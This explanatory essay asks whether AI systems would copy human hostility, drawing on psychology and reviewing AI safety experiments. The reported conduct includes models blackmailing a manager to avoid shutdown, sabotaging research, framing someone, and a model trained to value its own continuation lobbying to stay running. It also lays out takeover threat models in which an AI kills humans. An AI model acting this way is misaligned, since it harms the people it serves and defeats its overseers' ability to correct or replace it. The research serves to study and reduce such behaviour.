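# What turns people into enemies, and whether AI systems would react the same way

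## What would it mean for an AI to reenact human enmity?

Social psychologists and historians have long asked what turns people into enemies. Many of their answers emphasize situational triggers, which are circumstances that make hostility more likely whatever a person's character. For example, two groups may want the same scarce land, one group may feel threatened by another, or one side may hold power over people who cannot resist. People have recently begun to ask whether an AI in a comparable position might do what people do, because today's leading AI systems learn from a vast body of human writing that is full of such situations and how people acted in them.

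Suppose an AI agent handles a company's email. An agent is a language model, a program that produces text, connected to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading messages, sending them and moving files. One morning the agent reads that the company will switch it off at five that afternoon and replace it with another system. Other emails in the inbox show that the manager in charge is having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a safety test with a very similar scenario.

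The agent might take revenge by sending the letters to the whole staff without asking for anything. The company would switch it off at five as planned, so the agent would gain nothing from the harm, and it probably would have acted because it wanted to do harm. Of all the things the agent could do, this would be the clearest sign of enmity.

It might instead use the letters as leverage, promising the manager silence if he calls off the replacement. This coercion is limited evidence of hostility. An angry agent could make the threat, but so could one acting on calculation alone, since an agent with any unfinished goal has a reason to stay running. If the agent sends the letters even after the manager gives in, it wanted something besides survival, whereas dropping the matter would suggest that the threat was only a way to stay running.

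The agent might instead accept the news, finish the day's mail and write handover notes for its successor. This may reflect good character, or perhaps the situation never provoked hostility, training overrode it, or the agent recognised that it was probably in a test and behaved accordingly (researchers call this evaluation awareness).

Any of these could also be role-play. A secret affair, a deadline and a machine facing shutdown resemble the start of a thriller, and a system that is good at continuing text may just be writing the next scene. If the email account is real, the manager is harmed either way. But role-play should vary with how closely the situation resembles a story, whereas hostility should vary with how people treat the agent.

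### Language models and the characters they play

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first of two stages in building one, the network is given an enormous amount of mostly human text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its numbers to make each prediction a little better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs more than grammar, because it has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. The model in the example had David write a lukewarm reference. Anthropic similarly points out that angry and satisfied customers write different messages, so a model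 needs some grasp of anger to predict those messages well.

Next, in post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it until the Assistant replies the way they want. This produces the assistant persona, a character with a name such as Claude or ChatGPT. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that simulates it, much as one distinguishes David from whoever is writing about him. They think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the character.

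Developers cannot specify what the character should do in every situation. In situations they have not covered, according to Anthropic, the model may fall back on the understanding of human behaviour it absorbed in pretraining. This fallback, called the pretraining prior, is the main reason to expect human patterns of hostility in an AI.

Marks and colleagues suggest that resentment could arise this way. People generally believe they deserve moral consideration, so a character modelled on people may believe the same about itself. If the character also believes that humans have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work without its consent, the model may portray it as bearing a grudge, and may sabotage the developer as part of that portrayal. Marks and colleagues also consider a case in which the character bears no grudge. The model may be telling a story about a helpful assistant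 that goes bad, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant would then turn bad because the plot calls for it, without having planned to.

It is unsettled how much of an AI system's conduct comes from its persona. On one view, the network has no goals of its own, and every goal belongs to a character it simulates. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and wears the persona as a mask. Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between and leave the question open. It matters here because human psychology can only be a guide to conduct that comes from human-like characters. A network with a strange goal of its own could still do terrible harm, but there would be no particular reason to expect grudges or rage from it.

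### Scripts

In psychology, a script is a learned expectation of what happens, and who does what, in a familiar kind of situation. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced the idea in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975) and developed it in their book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977). The standard example is a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) divides the restaurant script into roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, bill), entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money), a sequence of scenes and a normal result. A reader who learns that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left will assume, without being told, that John ate.

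Bower and colleagues explain that people use scripts both to plan and carry out their own routines and to understand what other people do, in life or in text. A language model plainly has something like the second use, since it can continue a story about a restaurant. It is much less clear whether the same knowledge guides a model's own actions. Schank and Abelson's 1975 paper describes a program called SAM that used scripts to understand stories, but not to carry out routines of its own.

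*Human Aggression*, a research review by Anderson and Bushman (2002), summarises the psychologist L. Rowell Huesmann's theory that children learn aggressive scripts from violence in the media. In this theory, a person first selects a script to represent the situation and then takes a role in it. Repetition makes a script easier to recall, so a child who has seen guns used to settle several thousand disputes on television readily thinks of that solution. Scripts can also contain emotional conditions. A script for responding to a personal insult might prescribe retaliation, but only if anger is high or fear is low.

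Schank and Abelson reserved scripts for mundane situations and used a separate notion, the plan, for novel ones. Replacement by a newer AI system is a novel situation, since no human has been through it. If the email agent is following a script, the script must be borrowed from another situation. The agent could treat the news as a dismissal, as a betrayal, or as the film scene in which the machine turns on its makers. Its behavior would depend heavily on which script it borrowed, since most people who lose a job clear their desks and go home.

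### What counts as enmity

Aristotle approached enmity through its opposite, friendly feeling, which the *Rhetoric* defines as wishing someone good things for that person's own sake and trying as far as one can to bring them about. Enmity is then wishing someone ill, and not merely for one's own gain. In psychology, it is hostile affect toward a target, meaning anger, hatred or a wish to see the target suffer. Applied to a model, the term covers internal states or conduct that work like these, without implying that the model feels anything. Anthropic likewise does not treat evidence that emotion-like patterns influence a model's behaviour as evidence of subjective experience.

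Aristotle distinguishes anger from hatred in the *Rhetoric*. He defines anger as a painful impulse to take conspicuous revenge for an undeserved slight. It is always directed at particular people, the angry person wants them to feel the injury, and time can cure it. Hatred can be directed at a whole class, such as thieves, and needs no prior offence. Aristotle says the hater does not care whether his victims feel anything and wants them to cease to exist.

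An agent that exposed one manager's affair out of spite would look angry, while one that worked against people in general, including those who had never wronged it, would look more like it hated them. Hatred, on this account, causes no pain to the one who hates, so the second agent might be calm, and a composed tone is therefore poor evidence of goodwill.

Harming someone as a means to an end differs from harming them for its own sake. Anderson and Bushman compare robbery with assault. Both include an intention to hurt the victim, but the robber is typically after profit and the attacker after the injury itself. Psychologists call aggression instrumental when the harm serves some other end and reactive when anger or fear drives it. These motives can mix, since even angry retaliation may have a sensible purpose, such as discouraging the next provocation. That makes the revenge scene a little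 harder to interpret, although an agent with a few hours left has no next provocation to discourage unless it cares how the company will treat its successors.

Anderson and Bushman's definition of aggression requires an immediate intent to harm, so it excludes harm through indifference. This kind of harm features prominently in arguments about advanced AI. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes a line by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." On this view, human bodies are just material with other uses. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky argued that an AI bent on making paperclips gives up some paperclips if it leaves people alive. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds the case of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car without anyone needing to dislike them.

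If AI harms people this way, the psychology of enmity does little to explain it. The same essay also gives a reason beyond indifference for an AI to kill people. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, and the first might find it easier to kill them than to guard against a second. The AI would then be treating people as a danger without needing to hate them.

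### A chain of conditions

The argument that an AI would reenact human enmity has several steps, and it fails if any of them is wrong.

1. The situation reliably breeds hostility in people. If scarcity sets some groups fighting and others sharing, there is no steady pattern to copy.
2. Text records the pattern. Writing is a skewed sample of life: feuds fill novels and newspapers, while neighbours who settle a boundary over tea leave nothing behind.
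3. The model learns the link between the situation and the conduct. It could pick up the vocabulary of anger and miss what sets anger off, though it would then be rather bad at predicting people.
4. The link governs the AI's own conduct as well as that of the characters it writes. A model that can write a convincing vengeful butler has shown skill at writing butlers.
5. The link survives post-training. Training for patience and helpfulness might remove it, or suppress it only in the kinds of conversation that the training covered.
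6. The AI meets a situation that it reads as being of that kind. A notice of replacement might look like a betrayal, a routine software update or a test, and the AI must also cast itself as the injured party.

A conclusion that depends on many conditions can be doubtful even when each condition is likely. If each of the six conditions held four times in five, independently of the others, all six would hold about one time in four. The four-in-five figure is invented, and the conditions are surely not independent, so the calculation illustrates only how quickly doubt accumulates.

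Models can also learn hostility that no human situation ever produced, because the text they learn from includes fiction. Marks and colleagues name the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as bad role models that an assistant may draw on once it has learned that it is an AI. An AI under threat of shutdown might turn on people because machines in films do, even if real people under a comparable threat mostly stayed calm. So if a famous experiment on human hostility failed to replicate, that would weaken the case that an AI will copy real people, but not the case that it will copy fiction.

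### Opposition and overwhelming power

Enmity between AI and people could arise in two different situations. In the first, people oppose the AI by refusing what it wants, obstructing it, threatening it, or trying to replace it or shut it down. The email agent is in this situation, and it is weaker than the company it works for. In the second, the AI has such overwhelming power that people could not stop it from doing as it liked with them.

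Findings about opposition may not apply to power, or the reverse, because the two involve different parts of human psychology. People fear opponents who can harm them. A party that nobody can resist has little to fear, so if it treats the weak badly, the reason is more likely to be contempt, convenience or inattention. Aristotle argues that nobody aims at what he thinks he cannot attain, so an angry man always believes he can get revenge. If that holds for an AI, an agent that cannot retaliate might show no anger, and its calm would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it could.

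An AI's practical incentives would also depend on how powerful it is. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that for a weak AI, killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, and that such an AI might also make threats and carry them out to get people to back down. For a very powerful AI, that military advantage would be negligible. The commenter guesses that killing humanity would gain such an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for human survival, or for human death, would outweigh the gain. The essay's author answers that the essay was only about an AI that is completely indifferent, and that getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it good values.

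If the guess about resources is roughly right, enmity matters more as an AI's power grows. While an AI is struggling against people, it has practical reasons to harm them whether or not it bears them ill will. Once people can no longer threaten it, almost none of those reasons remain, and even a faint dislike could decide what happens to them. A war among powerful AI systems would be an exception, because they would take resources from people to get ahead of each other. The reply's writer thinks such a war is the most likely route to human extinction after an AI takeover.

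Opposition is also much easier to study than overwhelming power over people, because researchers can stage it with a handful of invented emails. They can only describe such power to an AI or simulate it in a game, and an AI that thinks the scenario is fictional may not act as it would if the power were real.

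## How could a situation call up conduct learned from human text?

Suppose a novel contains the words "When Ruth learned that her brother had sold the farm without telling her, she". A language model predicts the next words better if it has learned how people tend to react when a relative betrays them, and better still if it can tell whether Ruth is forgiving and whether the book is a comedy. Pretraining on a vast number of such passages trains the model to link a kind of situation, and a kind of character, to the conduct that usually follows.

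A formula makes the idea more exact:

P(conduct | situation) = Σ P(character | situation) × P(conduct | situation, character)

Each P is a probability, the bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the characters the model can write. The sum weights what each character would probably do in this situation by how probable it is that the model is writing that character.

Post-training mostly changes the first factor. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Training the network to answer a prompt in a certain way shifts weight toward characters who would have answered that way. In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) only shifts this weight, though Marks and colleagues think that goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

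But developers can only supply evidence about situations they thought to include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ordinary chat a model gives 99% of the weight to a helpful assistant who never blackmails anyone and 1% to a rogue machine that blackmails someone 90% of the time. The model would then blackmail someone in about 1% of chats. If an inbox full of secrets and deadlines raises the rogue machine's weight to 30%, the rate rises to 27%, even though each character behaves as it did before. Falling back on the pretraining prior would look roughly like this.

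The second factor could also produce hostility. The Assistant might stay the same character throughout and react to a threat or a humiliation as a person would, which is how situational triggers work. This route requires only ordinary people under pressure in the training text, rather than the villains the first route needs.

Much of the evidence that Marks and colleagues review concerns the first route. After researchers trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, the models said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, sabotaging someone's code is evidence of a malicious character, so a model trained to do it also behaves maliciously in other contexts. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled this effect. The same pattern was active when the model processed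 quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic applied this reasoning to a failure in its own models. In tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally encouraging such behaviour.
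2. The behaviour was a bad generalisation from some other part of training, such as training for skills.
3. Safety training had a gap, and in that gap the model reverted to its pretraining prior.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user, without the software tools that an agent uses. They argue that when the model was given an inbox and a plot, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

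One result that supports this comes from a test in which the AI could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This is what one would expect if post-training had attached good conduct to the character called Claude, because a different name would leave the model freer to play the role as some other character. The rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name did not restore all the good conduct trained into that character.

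Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the prior. They took a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and trained it further on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of clearly fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and act, and did not target blackmail. After generic chat training, the model misbehaved much less than one not trained on the stories. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with invented articles, blog posts and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

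The 65% blackmail rate comes from models that had received only a small, generic set of chat transcripts, before any reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good attempts at a task. A strong tendency to blackmail was therefore present very early, which fits the third hypothesis better than the other two. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the transcripts came from the reinforcement learning of a production model.

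The other argument for the third hypothesis is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model and found that alignment kept improving, even in the version without special documents. They take this as evidence against both rival hypotheses. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it bears much more on the first hypothesis than on the second, which attributes the behavior to training for other goals. The success of the stories doesn't identify the cause either, because good role models might reduce blackmail whatever caused it.

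A second set of experiments compared ways of filling the gap directly. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a temptation much like those in the tests and declines it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them lowered its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then regenerated the transcripts with an added instruction that led the AI to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still declined the temptation in these transcripts, but training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

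In the most efficient dataset, which looked nothing like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI is never tempted itself. Three million tokens of this brought the rate down to about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of the imitation temptations had. (The post's introduction gives the final rate as zero.) The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%, only slightly below Sonnet 4's starting rate.

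Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the imitation temptations, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that narrower training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. If a model has learned only not to blackmail people over email, the prior may still determine its behavior in many other situations.

The developer measured all these figures itself, on its own models and mostly with tests it designed. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of scenarios and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

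### Tests by other researchers

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct outside test of whether writing about AI shapes AI conduct, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with passages about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. Others learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved either badly or well.

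Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios about deception, shutdown, power and similar topics. The table shows the share of bad choices before any post-training. The added documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

| What the model read about AI | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
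| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Misbehaving AIs added only at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that ignored the content of the question would choose badly half the time. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that bad role models corrupt a model, since both figures are close to chance. The 74% is much stronger evidence, and so is the 9% in the other direction. Some of the effect may come from how closely the documents resembled the questions, although it also appeared in scenarios the documents did not cover.

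Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, while the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time. Oddly, the model given text about misbehaving AIs throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

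Tice and colleagues had much less success with stories than Anthropic did. They inserted friendly AIs into old novels, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and found these far less effective than documents that directly describe what AIs do under pressure. Anthropic's stories were about AIs acting on its constitution, and its models were more capable, so the results may not conflict. But most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, whether its AI is kind or murderous. The worst influence on AI systems could therefore be essays and news articles that spell out how an AI would deceive its makers, rather than fictional villains like HAL. The filter removed both kinds of text together, so this experiment cannot separate their effects.

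De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) also ran a small outside test of the claim that reasons teach better than examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, they trained a small model to put the final answers to maths problems in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training example also began with a sentence stating the policy, it boxed 94.5%. However, it still boxed 62.5% when that sentence was replaced with an irrelevant one saying that this was one question from a larger set, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for that. The stated reason helped, but much of the effect may have come from something other than its meaning.

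The same researchers ran a similar comparison with a less innocent trait, training models to regard their own continued operation as worth protecting. The training with the most explicit first-person reasons carried over most strongly to new scenarios. One of these models, acting as a university help desk during a change of accounts, kept recommending that the university leave it running, although the user had repeatedly asked only for a short incident note. Explicit reasons may therefore help bad conduct, as well as good, carry over to new situations. That could matter for enmity learned from human text, because people who write about a feud usually explain who started it and why the other side deserved what it got.

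### How well a learned character holds up

Some evidence suggests that later training can easily displace what a model absorbs from documents, in which case none of this would matter much. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment set in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. When the charter and profit later pointed to different crews, the models that had read about the charter still followed it 90% of the time.

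Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. The rate at which the models followed the charter fell to 13%. In conversation, these models still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking them about their values would have revealed almost nothing about the change.

Documents about the charter were also a weak substitute for example decisions. Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in those decisions. The documents raised adherence to these two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in another, and removing worked examples from the documents made the gains smaller. This supports Anthropic's idea that what a model has read fills gaps in its training, but only partly.

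Reinforcement learning makes what a model learns from documents even less stable. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents persisted through it, but their run rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) put the two in conflict. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised in a particular way.

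Halfway through this training, the models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end there was little difference. The constitution had a clearer effect on how the models justified their answers. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution reasoned that the rules did not cover the case. The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification at all.

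Khursheed and colleagues also found that teaching the constitution did not reduce misbehaviour in blackmail-type scenarios, and that versions with and without reasons for the rules performed about equally well. This is some evidence against Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, but the test was odd because the reason given for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. One of the three researchers works at Anthropic.

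These findings apply to a hostile prior as much as to a benign one. If a small amount of contrary training can overturn a learned disposition, developers could probably remove an inherited habit of retaliation from any situation they train on, but it would remain a problem in the situations they miss. Removing it may also be harder than these findings suggest, because the charter came from one batch of documents about an imaginary trade, whereas human quarrels appear throughout the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues cite a finding by Ji and colleagues that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining.

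### Machines in stories and people in conflict

The documents in these experiments were mostly about AIs. The main exception, the trading-ship experiment, taught rules for running a business and didn't involve quarrels. None of the experiments varied how much the models read about people in conflict. So they are fair evidence that a model can get its idea of how an AI behaves from text about AIs, but very little evidence about whether it would behave like a threatened neighbour or a humiliated employee.

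A model that Tice and colleagues trained on almost no text about AI still chose the bad action 31% of the time in one set of scenarios and 22% in the other. These choices can't simply be attributed to human examples, because a model that knows little about AI will also guess more, and guessing alone produces bad choices.

Tice and colleagues come somewhat closer with a personality test. In one question, a user asks an AI whether it is all right to destroy a rival's business as payback, with answers ranging from talking it over to spreading rumours. Models trained on text about well-behaved AIs scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than models trained on ordinary text, but hardly differed on broader traits such as agreeableness. Text about AIs therefore changed how models answered such questions, including ones about human grudges. This result doesn't show whether text about human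 grudges changes how a model behaves when someone threatens it.

Anthropic modelled its second batch of stories more closely on people. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the Assistant to generalise as a psychologically healthy human would, so they wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays composed in difficult conversations. Adding these to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though few of the stories had anything to do with shutdown. But the characters were still AIs, and the researchers say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well.

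Reactions that nobody seems to have trained are better evidence for the human route. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning appeared to get worse when it did. A developer has no reason to reward that, so it looks more like a prediction of what a person would do when a game is going badly, which is the effect we would expect from the second factor in the formula. Anthropic's work on emotion vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that track emotion concepts, examines such reactions more directly. But panic harms nobody, so this evidence does not show that a model would copy human revenge as readily.

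To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same text about AI but different text about people. Most quarrels would end in retaliation in the first model's text and in an apology in the second's. The researchers would then put both models in charge of the inbox. If the first blackmailed more often, that would show that human scripts influence how models behave.

### The objection of Yudkowsky and Soares

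Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI picks up human motives from human text in any usable form. They mainly argue against the hope that AI will treat people kindly. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that care for one's parents depends on details of human evolution, such as long childhoods and grandparents who help raise children. This care is rare even among mammals and birds, and an AI has no such evolutionary history. They expect an AI's preferences to relate to human ones only in a "tangential, strange, and complicated way".

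Another page of the site, *If AIs are trained on human data...*, concedes that such training makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but says this "doesn't help much". An AI may learn everything about the word "kindness" that helps it predict text and still have motives that come from a complex tangle of machinery. Even an AI that did care about people could care in a slightly wrong way, and keep them alive against their will.

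Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss inherited hostility on these pages, but the argument should apply to it equally, since resentment and revenge also have an evolutionary history that no AI shares. If learning motives from human text distorts love, it presumably distorts hatred too. There would then be no reason to expect an AI to turn against people in the circumstances that turn people against each other.

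On their view, an AI would have to reproduce kindness almost exactly for it to protect anyone, whereas a garbled version of hostility could still be dangerous, and so could a motive unrelated to either. If the objection is right, human psychology is a weaker guide to when an AI would do harm, but harm is no less likely.

For present models, the evidence answers part of the objection. Changing the AI's name, or having a model read about well-behaved AIs, shifted conduct in a direction that a person could have predicted. If the link between text and conduct were wholly strange, these interventions should have had erratic effects. Other results fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view better. An irrelevant sentence had much of the effect of a reason, reading about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining left a model better behaved after post-training, and models kept praising a charter that they had stopped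 following. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap between what models said Claude believes and what they said they themselves believe.

Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligence, and no experiment on today's models can test how a superintelligence would behave. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that much more reinforcement learning could give models goals that don't belong to any human-like character. They had not found their account becoming less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausible that it will.

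## What can a psychology experiment run on a language model show?

In a typical psychology experiment, researchers change one feature of a situation, such as whether someone insults the participant, and see whether people behave differently. Many researchers now run such experiments on language models, usually by pasting the scenario into a prompt and recording the reply. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for doing so. Some researchers want a cheap substitute for human participants, while others want to learn about the AI system itself and use the human results for comparison.

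Experiments on a language model can be informative even if the model is a poor substitute for people, because they can show how the model itself behaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people retaliate when a colleague takes credit for their work, and that a model in the same position retaliates 90% of the time. Anyone who used the model as a substitute would wrongly conclude that people retaliate three times as often as they do. But a company about to give that model access to its email account would want to know how often it retaliates.

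Conversely, a model might correctly predict that 30% of people retaliate, yet never retaliate itself. To find out how the model reacts, researchers have to put it in the situation.

### Evidence that models can simulate people

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues proposed using a language model as a substitute for human survey respondents. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person backstories with demographic facts and had it answer survey questions as each person. They called this method silicon sampling, and defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely the simulated answers match the patterns of attitudes in real groups. They argued that a model contains many biases rather than one, so a description of a Republican woman should produce opinions common among Republican women. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the simulated answers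 reproduced attitude patterns from US surveys, including the American National Election Studies.

Experiments matter more than opinion surveys here because they show how people respond when a situation changes. In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* in *Nature*. They collected 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 the profile of an imaginary American and the material from one condition of an experiment, and GPT-4 predicted that person's answers. The predicted effect was the difference between its average answers in two conditions.

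These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff. It was lower for 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. The paper's revised version uses a current model, Claude Opus 5.5, which receives information about a person and answers new questions in that person's place. The table shows how often different guesses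 matched people's own answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey.

| Source of the guess | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

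The interviews clearly helped, and the best simulation's agreement with people's answers came within seven points of people's agreement with themselves. But a model given only demographic facts did barely better than predicting the most common answer for everyone.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) had the more ambitious aim of predicting behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. If we convert their scores into probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted choices better than specialised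 psychological models in all but one experiment. It kept its advantage when the story around a task changed from spaceships looking for treasure to magic carpets, which had not appeared in its training data.

These results make it fairly likely that models learn a good deal about how people respond to situations, which is one of the conditions for reenacting human enmity. They are weaker evidence about enmity itself. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but found significant difficulties with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Those topics are much closer to human conflict than most survey questions.

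### Memorised studies and small changes of wording

A model may reproduce the result of a famous experiment because its training text described it. If a researcher asks a model to play a boy at Robbers Cave, the summer-camp study in which two groups of boys became enemies, the model may repeat the textbook account. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that researchers who simulated several classic experiments named this contamination as a problem. A recited result is no evidence about people nobody has studied, and very little evidence about what the model would do in a situation it did not recognise.

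Memorisation cannot fully explain GPT-4's success, since it also did well on experiments that were not public when its training text ended. But a model can rely on familiar phrasing without having memorised a particular result. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes only a letter. In one scenario, they changed the reason for cutting off an elder's beard from shaming him to shaving him.

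People rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the average rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Four models' ratings of the original scenarios had correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 or more. On the reworded scenarios, the correlation was 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for the Llama model it was built on, so training on human choices had not helped.

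Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar, rather than to situations with a similar meaning. The experiment is good evidence about the four models it tested, but they are old, and a current model might well distinguish shaming from shaving. Llama's and Centaur's ratings already shifted more than those of the two OpenAI models. Still, the problem may extend beyond moral ratings. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) reports that models predicting human behaviour often rely on accidental patterns in the data, so their predictions can be badly wrong under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship.

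The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to include, and how to collect answers on a scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 2026 analysis of a European survey in which adding just the country's name raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

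Sensitivity to wording is a defect when a language model stands in for human subjects, but it is part of how a working AI system behaves. If an agent turns hostile when an email describes replacing it as a betrayal, but stays calm when the email calls the change a migration, an experiment that used only one wording would miss one of the agent's real reactions.

### Too little variation

People in the same situation do different things, whereas a model often gives the same response each time. In one demonstration from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model had to choose one of two outcomes and chose the same one 200 times out of 200. When asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, the same model correctly described a 70–30 split, so it had information about the variation that its individual choices didn't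 reflect.

Post-training probably contributes to this uniformity. It teaches a model to give the best reply it can. If one answer is right 70% of the time, the best single guess is always that answer, so all 200 members of a simulated crowd give it.

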